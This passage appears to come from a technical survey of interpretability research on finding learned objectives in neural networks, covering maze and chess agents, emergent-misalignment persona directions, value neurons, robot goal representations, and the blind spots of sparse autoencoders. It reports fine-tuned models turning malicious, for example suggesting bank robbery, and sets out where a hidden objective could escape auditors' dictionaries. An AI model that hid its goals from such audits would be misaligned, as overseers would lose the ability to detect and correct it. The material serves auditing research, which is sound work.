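An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), looked for a goal inside a network trained to move a mouse through a maze to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The study found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese's location.

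They tested these channels at squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. In 200 mazes, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also have a weak influence unrelated to the cheese's location. Even if the channels fully controlled the mouse's course, the move wouldn't change every time, because a new cheese location doesn't always call for a new move at that square.

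Changing a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that depth, was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues averaged the probability of each move on the direct route to the chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese to the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. An auditor who found only the first channel could steer the mouse fairly well and might think she had found the network's whole representation of the goal.

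The eleven channels also don't determine whether the mouse pursues the cheese. It sometimes didn't go to the edited location, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The channels seem to supply a location to a process that also depends on other things. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project from a training course, looked for the rest of that process in the last convolutional layer. Many channels there can be read as "go up" or "go right", and they often pointed to the top right corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The preference for the corner may therefore be built into the channels that compute directions, with no separate state that encodes the corner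 as a goal.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 109 million parameters, without the search. The researchers tested whether it considers future moves when choosing the next one. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, because these were less likely to be solvable with simple heuristics.

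Each solution begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of the position that affected which move was best, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network's run on the original position. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most important unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

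They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, and setting only the one for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

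Future moves therefore affect the network's choice, but they are part of a plan, not a criterion for choosing among plans. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

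Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on a set of "forgotten" puzzles and concludes that look-ahead still works normally on them, but learned priors override it. An auditor who found a working search process in a network could therefore still be wrong about what the network would do.

### Differences from large models

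The Sokoban network was unusually easy to read because its design gives every channel the layout of the board. A researcher can lay a channel over the level and see that its high values trace a box's route. Similarly, the chess network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could guess where it would store information about a future move. In language models, neither neurons nor text positions correspond so obviously to the parts of a plan.

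The Sokoban network's main layers also apply functions to each number separately, so individual channels in those layers are more meaningful than single coordinates in a language model's residual stream. The two layers that first process the picture have no such functions, and the researchers had to combine their weights before interpreting them.

Small networks are also easier to inspect. One team examined 96 channels by hand and still left 21 unlabeled, while a language model may have thousands of dimensions in each of dozens of layers, and many more features than dimensions. The Sokoban network deals with only a few kinds of object and four directions, so it has little need for superposition. That may be why sparse autoencoders added nothing to what its channels already showed, and we can infer little from this about how useful they are for larger networks.

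The small agents also had one task each, and researchers knew roughly what to look for. The levels contained visible targets or cheese, and a few experiments could check whether a channel tracked them. A language model does many tasks, and its objective, if it has one, may concern something no researcher has thought to label. The Sokoban network can't show whether one objective would guide such a model across all its tasks, because its only task was pushing boxes.

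## What has been found in language models

The best-known studies of large language models have located things that could be mistaken for a learned objective: a trait that changes how a model behaves in many situations, a model's estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and a task goal that the experimenters wrote into the prompt. They have not located an objective that a model learned in ordinary training. Some of the things they did locate are compact and others are spread out, which is only indirect evidence about the form an objective would take.

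### Directions for misbehaviour

Further training on a narrow task, or *fine-tuning*, can change a language model's behaviour far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*, and it largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

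In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a dictionary of 2.1 million directions to compare activations in the middle layer before and after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 directions that had become more active, and kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.

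The most effective of the ten directions was labelled the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The direction was active in every misaligned model examined. However, the method could find only directions in the SAE's dictionary, and an SAE never reconstructs an activation completely.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. A single feature in Gemma 3 27B, which normally responds to users' attempts to turn the assistant "evil", had a larger effect, raising the rate to 62% in a model fine-tuned on good advice. About a fifth of the features Vetter and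 colleagues selected by apparent meaning could induce misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found without using SAEs that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data represent misalignment along similar directions.

Other results suggest that emergent misalignment has more than one component. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced different answers to the same prompt: one led to megalomaniac declarations, another to strict rules about gender, and the third to calls for mass mobilization. The features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen also failed to suppress it reliably. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar asymmetry, in which boosting certain features restored good behaviour but steering many of them the other way caused little misalignment.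 These features seem to protect against misbehaviour rather than drive it, so an auditor who looked only for a malicious persona would miss part of what controls the behaviour.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a compact structure related to misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words of the response were identical, any difference in the activations over those words had to come from the description. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about

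$$\frac{4}{5120} \approx 0.0008.$$

The overlap between subject areas averaged 0.51. Three versions of the model that others had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also shifted in nearly the same direction.

The trait these studies located may not be an objective. We would expect malicious answers to many questions from a model with a malicious objective, but also from one that imitates a certain kind of character, just as an actor can deliver a villain's lines without sharing the villain's goals. The evaluations mostly scored single answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. To show that the model had an objective, researchers would need evidence that it compares options and picks those that serve some goal.

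### An estimate of success

An inner optimizer has to rate its options, so a state that tracks how well things are going would resemble an objective more closely than a persona does. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such a state in models that solve mathematical problems. They defined the value of a partial solution $s$ as the probability that the model will go on to reach the right answer:

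$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s\,],$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model continued the same partial solution 100 times and got the right answer 70 times, we would estimate the value at 0.7.

They trained a small probe to predict this value from one layer's activations, and then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. It predicted almost as well with fewer than 1% of the coordinates, or about 50 of the 5,120 in a 14-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues call these coordinates *value neurons*. They also found what they call *dopamine neurons*, which track how much each paragraph of a solution changes the value:

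$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 has a $\delta_t$ of 0.3.

Xu and colleagues point out that all of a network's information about a yes-or-no outcome can in principle be summarized in one number, so it is unsurprising that such an estimate can be compact. They also suggest that important, frequently needed information gets dedicated neurons, which fits the earlier argument that a constantly varying rating should get its own direction. But the pruning test shows only that a few coordinates are enough for the prediction, and the other 99% may contain the same information.

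Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematical problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing random coordinates barely affected this accuracy. They also tested recall of facts in one layer, where removing the value neurons changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

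The intervention shows that these coordinates matter for reasoning, but it is weak evidence that they matter because they encode value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that just have large activations. That overlap is more plausible because accuracy fell to 48.2% when they removed layer 3 coordinates chosen with Wanda, a general-purpose pruning method that doesn't consider reward.

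Even a perfect estimate of reward would not by itself be an objective. A weather forecaster can predict rain without trying to cause it. A model might use its estimate to set how confident it sounds, or not use it at all. Xu and colleagues showed that dopamine neurons can guide a search over partial solutions, but in that setup an outside program selects among the solutions.

A better test would be to raise the activations of the value neurons while the model considers one of two possible next steps, and check whether the model then chooses that step more often. If it did, researchers would still need to find out what the estimate measures. In the problems used to train the probe, the correct answers may nearly always be the ones that look like textbook solutions, in which case the probe could not distinguish correctness from resemblance to a textbook solution.

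### A goal square in the prompt

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues located a task goal that came from the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B received each grid as text, with the letter G marking the goal. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, to predict what each square contained.

A flexible probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It found 83 to 99% of the goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. On the largest grids, its best guess was still less than two steps from the goal on average. The researchers examined an early, a middle and a late layer. The early layer already contained information about the goal, but the probe read it most precisely in the middle layer.

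A linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy on grids where the flexible one reached 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the probe may be to blame. It received the activation $h$ together with the coordinates $(x, y)$ of the square in question, so its score for "this square is the goal" had the form

$$w \cdot h + a x + b y + c.$$

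Changing the activation changes this score by the same amount for every square, so the probe would rank the squares in the same order on every grid, wherever the goal was. It could not have located the goal even if the model had encoded the goal's row and column along two simple directions.

The researchers also made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whereas copying them at all layers always did. They conclude that the information the model uses to choose a move is distributed across layers.

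That is plausible, but redundancy could also explain the failures. By the time an experimenter changes the grid's activations in a middle layer, attention may already have copied the goal's location to other positions. If the experimenter instead changes the last position, later layers can read the goal from the grid again. The success of copying at all layers is also less informative than it seems, because replacing the grid's activations at every layer with those from a different grid gives the rest of the model almost exactly what it would have received from a different prompt.

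Reasoning also changed what the probes could decode. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, while the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. An auditor who read the activations just before the model acted would therefore learn more about its next step and less about where it was heading.

The study's best hint of a learned preference is the model's attraction to useless keys. When a grid had two equally short routes and one contained such a key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The probes tested for the goal, the agent, walls and open squares, but not for keys, so we don't know what form this attraction takes inside the model.

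### Goals and movements in robots

Vision-language-action models extend language models to robots. They take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five of these models, mostly in simulation. One of them, π0.5, processes the images and instruction with a vision-language network called PaliGemma and generates the movements with a separate *action expert*.

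A classifier trained on activations from a late layer of the action expert identified which of four tasks the robot was doing with 72% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Of the 1,024 dimensions, the 20 most useful for classification overlapped very little with those that most affected the robot's movements. In PaliGemma, classification accuracy rose from 56% in the first layer to 76% in a later one and then fell to 69%, similar to the pattern in GPT-OSS-20B.

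To test whether the two sets of dimensions were separable, Grant and colleagues copied the 20 goal dimensions from one task into a run of another. The robot still completed its original task every time in three of five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth. Copying all 1,024 dimensions made it fail completely in four of the five. Grant and colleagues conclude that goals and movements are separable, though they acknowledge that the test doesn't show direct control over the choice of goal. If the 20 dimensions had set the goal, the robot should have switched tasks. The evidence for separability is also weak, because copying 15 movement dimensions left the original task intact too. The action expert may tolerate changes to a few dimensions, whatever they encode.

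The models often encoded information about the instruction without using it. Probes identified the type of prompt, such as a normal or negated instruction, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 97% of 30 trials. Grant and colleagues found that the models relied on the instruction mainly when the scene left the task unclear.

In another experiment they did gain control over the choice of goal. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and added the difference between the activations produced by the true instruction and those produced by the filler. One version added a separate difference at each position in the instruction, and another averaged the differences into a single direction and added it everywhere. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the chosen task.

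| Model | Filler only | True instruction | Single direction | Separate difference at each position | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 | 93 | 75 | – | 4 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 92 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 2 | 96 | – | 56 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 91 | – | 93 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20 | 100 | – | 27 | 20 |

The same kind of goal can therefore be compact in one network and more spread out in another. A single direction was enough in π0.5, but it never worked in SmolVLA, where the edit had to differ from position to position. X-VLA mixes the instruction into its encoding of the image, so the edit had to cover the image positions too. In OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and instructions in a single network, the edits had little effect. The form of a goal depended on the network's design even when the researchers knew exactly what the goal was, so an auditor probably can't assume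 that a learned objective will take the same form in every model.

### Switches

A single direction that changes a model's behaviour in many situations might do so by activating a mechanism that involves many layers and thousands of features, much as a small light switch controls a circuit that runs through a whole house. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show that the model stores its objective there.

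Suppose a model has two ways of responding to a prompt $x$. The first, $A(x)$, produces helpful answers and the second, $B(x)$, produces malicious ones. A direction $w$ determines which one it uses:

$$y = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } w \cdot h \le \theta, \\ B(x) & \text{if } w \cdot h > \theta. \end{cases}$$

Adding enough of $w$ to the activation $h$ makes the model malicious, and removing $w$ makes it helpful again (if the threshold $\theta$ is above zero). Both experiments would work no matter how widely $B$ was distributed. They would locate the switch but not show whether $B$ contains an objective or just a large collection of habits.

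A switch could produce a gradual response to steering. As Nadaf added more of the persona subspace to the original model, the misalignment rate rose from 0% through 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8% to 45.4%. If the switch's threshold varied between prompts, each increase would push more prompts over it, and the misalignment rate would rise gradually.

Several findings about emergent misalignment fit the idea of a switch. Wang and colleagues produced the misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding bad answers, which gives a model much less information than examples of bad answers do. They suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. Building or dismantling a complicated malicious objective would probably take more information than this, but turning an existing mechanism on or off could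 take fairly little.

Nadaf's deletion experiments support the same interpretation, although less clearly. When Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0%. Deleting it only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, removed 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for acquiring the misbehaviour than for carrying it out. But Nadaf points out that the later deletion may have been a weaker intervention. The earlier deletion also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have prevented misalignment by blocking most of what the training taught. All these results come from one model.

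Editing the weights after fine-tuning worked even less well. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weights that write to the residual stream, but steering at the usual strength still brought the misbehaviour back. About 97% of the persona subspace had re-formed within the directions the edit was supposed to clear. This could mean the mechanism is distributed, but Nadaf's explanation is that the edits targeted directions in the weights that were almost unrelated to misalignment.

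The robot π0.5 is a clearer example because we can see what its switch controls. Adding one direction in an early layer of PaliGemma made the robot complete the chosen task in 75% of runs, even though the action expert generates the movements. The direction came from runs in which the robot was already doing that task in the same scene. The researchers acknowledge that the edit restores a goal the model can already carry out.

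Activations in the action expert directed the robot to a place rather than encoding the goal of picking up an object. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations during one task and copied them into the model during another, and π0.5 followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. They then repeated the experiment with a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its original place. The arm went to the old location in all 50 trials and closed even if nothing was there.

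The earlier test for a maze agent, changing its target from red things to blue ones, could also distinguish an objective from a switch that only turns it on or off. Suppose a language model subtly recommends one company's products in conversations about many subjects, and researchers find a direction that turns this bias on and off. If the direction is only a switch, they will not be able to use it to redirect the bias to another company. An auditor could still use the direction as a warning sign, but she would have to trace what it turns on to learn what the model favours.

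## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" by searching an SAE's dictionary. If a learned objective lay in the part of an activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, researchers could examine every entry without finding it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation $h$ from one place in a network and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions:

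$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Each dictionary entry has a direction $d_i$ of length 1. An encoder uses $h$ to compute $z_i$, the entry's strength on the current input, which is usually zero and never negative. The bias vector $b$ is the same for every input. The dictionary has many more entries than $h$ has dimensions, but often only a few dozen are active at once.

In the standard version, training adjusts the directions, the encoder and the bias to minimize the average of

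$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The 2 only simplifies a later formula. Many recent SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest entries on each input, a design called TopK.

The reconstruction error is $h - \hat h$. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained,

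$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0.1 explains 90% of the variance. Good scores don't guarantee that the entries match anything the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

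Gao and colleagues found that as dictionaries grow, the error falls toward a floor above zero. They speculated that activations contain some dense structure, such as random noise, that a few entries at a time can't capture.

### Noise, poor fitting or missing features

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether linear functions could predict an SAE's error from the activation it was trying to rebuild. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models running on ordinary text. The functions predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length, which they could not have done if the errors were random. The results varied between SAEs, from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for its squared length.

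Larger dictionaries also did badly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. So if a dictionary does badly on certain passages, an auditor shouldn't expect a larger one to do well on them.

The predictable half of the error looks like poor fitting. If a matrix $M$ gives a good estimate $Mh$ of the error, the SAE must consistently fail to rebuild certain directions, which researchers could identify by studying $M$. Engels and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the SAE merely makes all its active entries too weak.

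The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is harder to interpret. In the middle layers, its size changed little as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. When the researchers trained new SAEs on this error alone, the SAEs fitted it poorly and learned features that were less interpretable. It probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn.

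Replacing the model's activations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions made it predict text less accurately, and the nonlinear error contributed to the damage in proportion to its size. This doesn't rule out that the error is just noise, because adding noise would also have done damage. Gurnee had earlier found that SAE errors did more harm than random changes of the same size. Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later found that this gap disappeared when they compared SAE errors with changes along the difference between two real activations, instead of along random directions. The harm may therefore show only that the model is sensitive to changes in the directions its activations normally vary in.

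Another result is better evidence against the noise explanation. Choosing better strengths for the same entries reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, but predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. At least some of the nonlinear error is therefore information that earlier layers had already computed, though that information may have nothing to do with an objective. An auditor with a particular suspicion could test it by training a probe on the errors alone. If the probe could detect whether something red was in view, for example, the SAE must have missed some information about red things.

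### When one direction dominates the score

The FVU can also be low while an SAE misses much of what an activation represents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on models in which a few coordinates take enormous values at a few positions in the text. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. They put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions content variance.

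We can work out how much this distorts the score. Let $V_1$ be the variance along the dominant direction and $V_c$ the content variance, and let $E_1$ and $E_c$ be the squared errors in the same two parts. If $w_1 = V_1/(V_1 + V_c)$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{E_1 + E_c}{V_1 + V_c} = w_1 \frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1 - w_1)\frac{E_c}{V_c}.$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $E_1$ is close to zero, and

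$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

If the dominant direction has 99% of the variance, the content error is 100 times the reported error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was about 890 times the reported error. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. The formula relating the two errors was accurate to within 0.2% in every model that Delisle and Tan measured.

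Delisle and Tan partly fixed this problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The content error fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Researchers may miss the problem if they report only the FVU, but they will still usually find a substantial gap if they report the content error separately.

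The dominant direction also makes an SAE's most important entries unreliable. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 entries had no close match in another run. Only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly picked entries would have had no match.

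A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and the SAE has to rebuild the activation $(10, 0)$. It could use one entry along $(1, 0)$ with strength 10. It could also use two entries, along $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, each with strength 10:

$$10\,(0.5,\ 0.87) + 10\,(0.5,\ -0.87) = (10,\ 0).$$

Both solutions are exact, and so are countless others, so different runs may produce different ones. If a researcher removes one of the two entries, the other leaves a large false signal of 8.7 in the second coordinate. The model then does badly only because she has disturbed a cancellation that the SAE itself created, but she concludes that the removed entry was important.

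The two-entry solution uses a total strength of 20 instead of 10, so penalizing total strength should discourage it. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 entries that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training also made the top entries far more consistent. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44 to 68% of entries had a match.

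An auditor who finds an entry that looks like an objective should train a second SAE and look for it again. If it's missing, she still can't dismiss it, because the second SAE may have divided the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual entries often fail to recur, but the subspaces they span mostly do.

### A small signal with a large effect

Even without a dominant direction, variance is a poor measure of importance. Suppose we scale a layer's activations so that their total variance is 1, and the network encodes a rating $s$ along a direction $u$. If the rating has 0.1% of the variance, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$. An SAE that left it out entirely might have an FVU of 10.1% instead of 10%, a change no researcher would notice. But suppose that a later layer reads the rating with a gain of 30, using the weights $30u$:

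$$(30u) \cdot (s\,u) = 30\,s.$$

The result has a standard deviation of about 0.95, nearly as large as that of the entire activation, so it could easily determine what the network does.

No individual weight has to be very large. If the layer has 4,096 dimensions and $u$ involves them equally, each weight is only $30/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.47$. The gain also amplifies anything else that lies along $u$, but this interference would be smaller than the rating if the rest of the variance were spread evenly. Each direction would then have only $1/4096$, or 0.024%, of that variance, and the rating's standard deviation would be about twice that of the background.

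A share of 0.1% isn't an extreme assumption either. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for nearly all the variance at that layer, which leaves about 0.11% for everything else the model represents there.

Networks may have some reason to avoid faint signals, because many training methods penalize large weights. Researchers can also measure importance more directly by replacing activations with reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. This measure can disagree with the FVU. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from each selected layer of a model to the next selected one, and trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map could not predict. In Pythia-1.4B, their reconstructions explained 78 to 86% of the variance, while ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90%. But when they replaced the activations of four layers at once,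 with each SAE reading activations from the unmodified model, their method preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level.

The advantage was less consistent in a more realistic test, where earlier replacements had already altered the activations each SAE received. Ordinary SAEs did better when very few entries could be active, and the new method did better when 160 or more could be. Still, the result supports a reasonable reply to worries about reconstruction error, namely that an SAE can explain less of the variance yet keep more of what the model uses.

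The model's average loss can also fail to show what a reconstruction omits. Poduval and colleagues' reconstructions with 320 active entries raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398, an increase of 0.138. Suppose an objective affects only one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average then rises by 0.0005, which would be too small to notice within an increase of 0.138. An objective that acted only on rare opportunities could therefore disappear from the reconstruction without much effect on either score.

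### Which features can stay in the error

An SAE has a reason to ignore a faint signal. Suppose the signal has strength $a$ on some input, and the dictionary already has an entry that points exactly along it. If the SAE gives that entry strength $z$, the relevant part of the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + 2\lambda z,$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda$. If $a$ is less than $\lambda$, the best permitted strength is zero. The improvement in reconstruction isn't worth the price, so the signal stays in the error.

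Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general version. If the error vector on every input has length at most $\lambda$, adding an entry to an otherwise settled dictionary can't reduce the loss, and no dictionary of any size has a lower loss. Lowering $\lambda$ can recover fainter signals, but it makes the explanation less sparse because more entries become active on each input.

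Stronger signals may remain in the error too. Training could reduce the error by letting an existing entry absorb some of the missing feature, and Dorrell works out when this would pay. Let $s$ be the strength of the missing feature, measured from its average, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance. Let $\theta$ be the angle between its direction and that of an entry. The feature can stay in the error only if, for every entry,

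$$-\cos\theta \ \text{ lies between } \ \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\, s_{\min} \ \text{ and } \ \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\, s_{\max},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of $s$ on inputs where that entry is off. The reason is that entries can't have negative strength. To absorb a feature that goes both up and down while the entry is off, the SAE would have to turn the entry on for many more inputs and pay for them.

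For example, suppose a missing rating is equally likely to be $a$ or $-a$, whatever else is active. Its variance is $a^2$, so the condition becomes $|\cos\theta| \le \lambda/a$. If the rating is ten times as strong as $\lambda$, it can stay in the error as long as its overlap with every entry is at most 0.1. If it is half as strong, the limit is 0.2. A weak rating that varies in every context can therefore stay in the error even if it overlaps somewhat with existing entries. An SAE could still reduce its loss by giving a strong rating a new entry, but training may not reach that solution.

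Dorrell's result is different when one feature depends on another. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature never varies while a "dog" entry is off. The range in the formula shrinks to a single point, and the condition almost always fails. An optimal dictionary would then have to include some of the "labrador" direction in the "dog" entry, even if the two directions were unrelated.

A context-dependent objective could behave the same way. Suppose a model favours one company's products only in conversations about travel. An optimal SAE might include part of this preference in its entry for travel instead of leaving it in the error. An auditor would see that the entry was active in every conversation about travel, label it "travel", and have no obvious reason to look further.

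These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derives them for SAEs that penalize activation strength. They don't directly cover TopK SAEs, where a faint signal can be left out because only the $k$ strongest entries stay active. Dorrell also tested related conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 entries, no pair violated them on the kind of text used for training, but some pairs did on French and German text and on code. A dictionary that describes a model well on familiar text may therefore describe it poorly in the unusual situations where a learned objective would be easiest to distinguish from the training objective.

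### Where a learned objective would end up

The reconstruction error is only one of the places where an auditor could lose track of an objective:

| Form of the objective | Where an SAE would probably put it | Would it appear in the reconstruction error? |
|---|---|---|
| A rating that varies on nearly every input | Two opposite entries that are active often | Only if it is too weak or poorly fitted |
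| A goal that stays the same on every input | The bias | No |
| A preference divided among many situations | Many narrow entries | Mostly not |
| A preference implicit in the weights | Nowhere | No |

SAEs are built on the assumption that features are sparse, but Dorrell's analysis suggests that they can still represent a constantly varying rating. When an SAE represents a single quantity that is active more than half the time, the best solution is a pair of entries that point in opposite directions. One would represent ratings above some middle value and the other those below it. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, with entries active on 10 to 50% of inputs. An auditor who ignored these entries because they were active in too many unrelated contexts might discard the rating she was looking for.

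A constant goal is harder to notice. Suppose a maze agent has a state that encodes "go to red things" and never changes. The SAE can copy this state into its bias, where it is mixed with everything else that stays constant. The state then adds nothing to the error or the variance, so the FVU would be the same even if the state were far larger. Something similar happens in Dorrell's one-dimensional case to a signal that has the same extreme value on most inputs. If the goal were on 90% of the time, the bias would include it, and the SAE would have an entry only for the other 10%. The auditor might find this entry and label it as something about those unusual inputs, without realizing that it marks the goal's absence.

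A preference can also be split among many entries. As dictionaries grow, broad features tend to divide into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate features for its digits, its letters and other cases. Dorrell shows that this could continue until the dictionary has a separate entry for each data point. A preference for red things might become entries for red doors, red keys and red gems, each of which seems to describe an object. The reconstruction could still be excellent. If the auditor knew the direction $u$ along which a later layer reads the rating, she could compute $u \cdot d_i$ for every entry and see that all the red objects raise the rating. Without that direction, she would have to notice the pattern among thousands of labels.

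Methods that only reconstruct activations, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), cannot capture implicit objectives like the Sokoban network's preference for short routes, even with no reconstruction error.

A large reconstruction error is therefore a reason for caution, but a small one is only slightly reassuring. In response, researchers have built tools meant to explain how a network computes its activations.

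### Dictionaries that follow the computation

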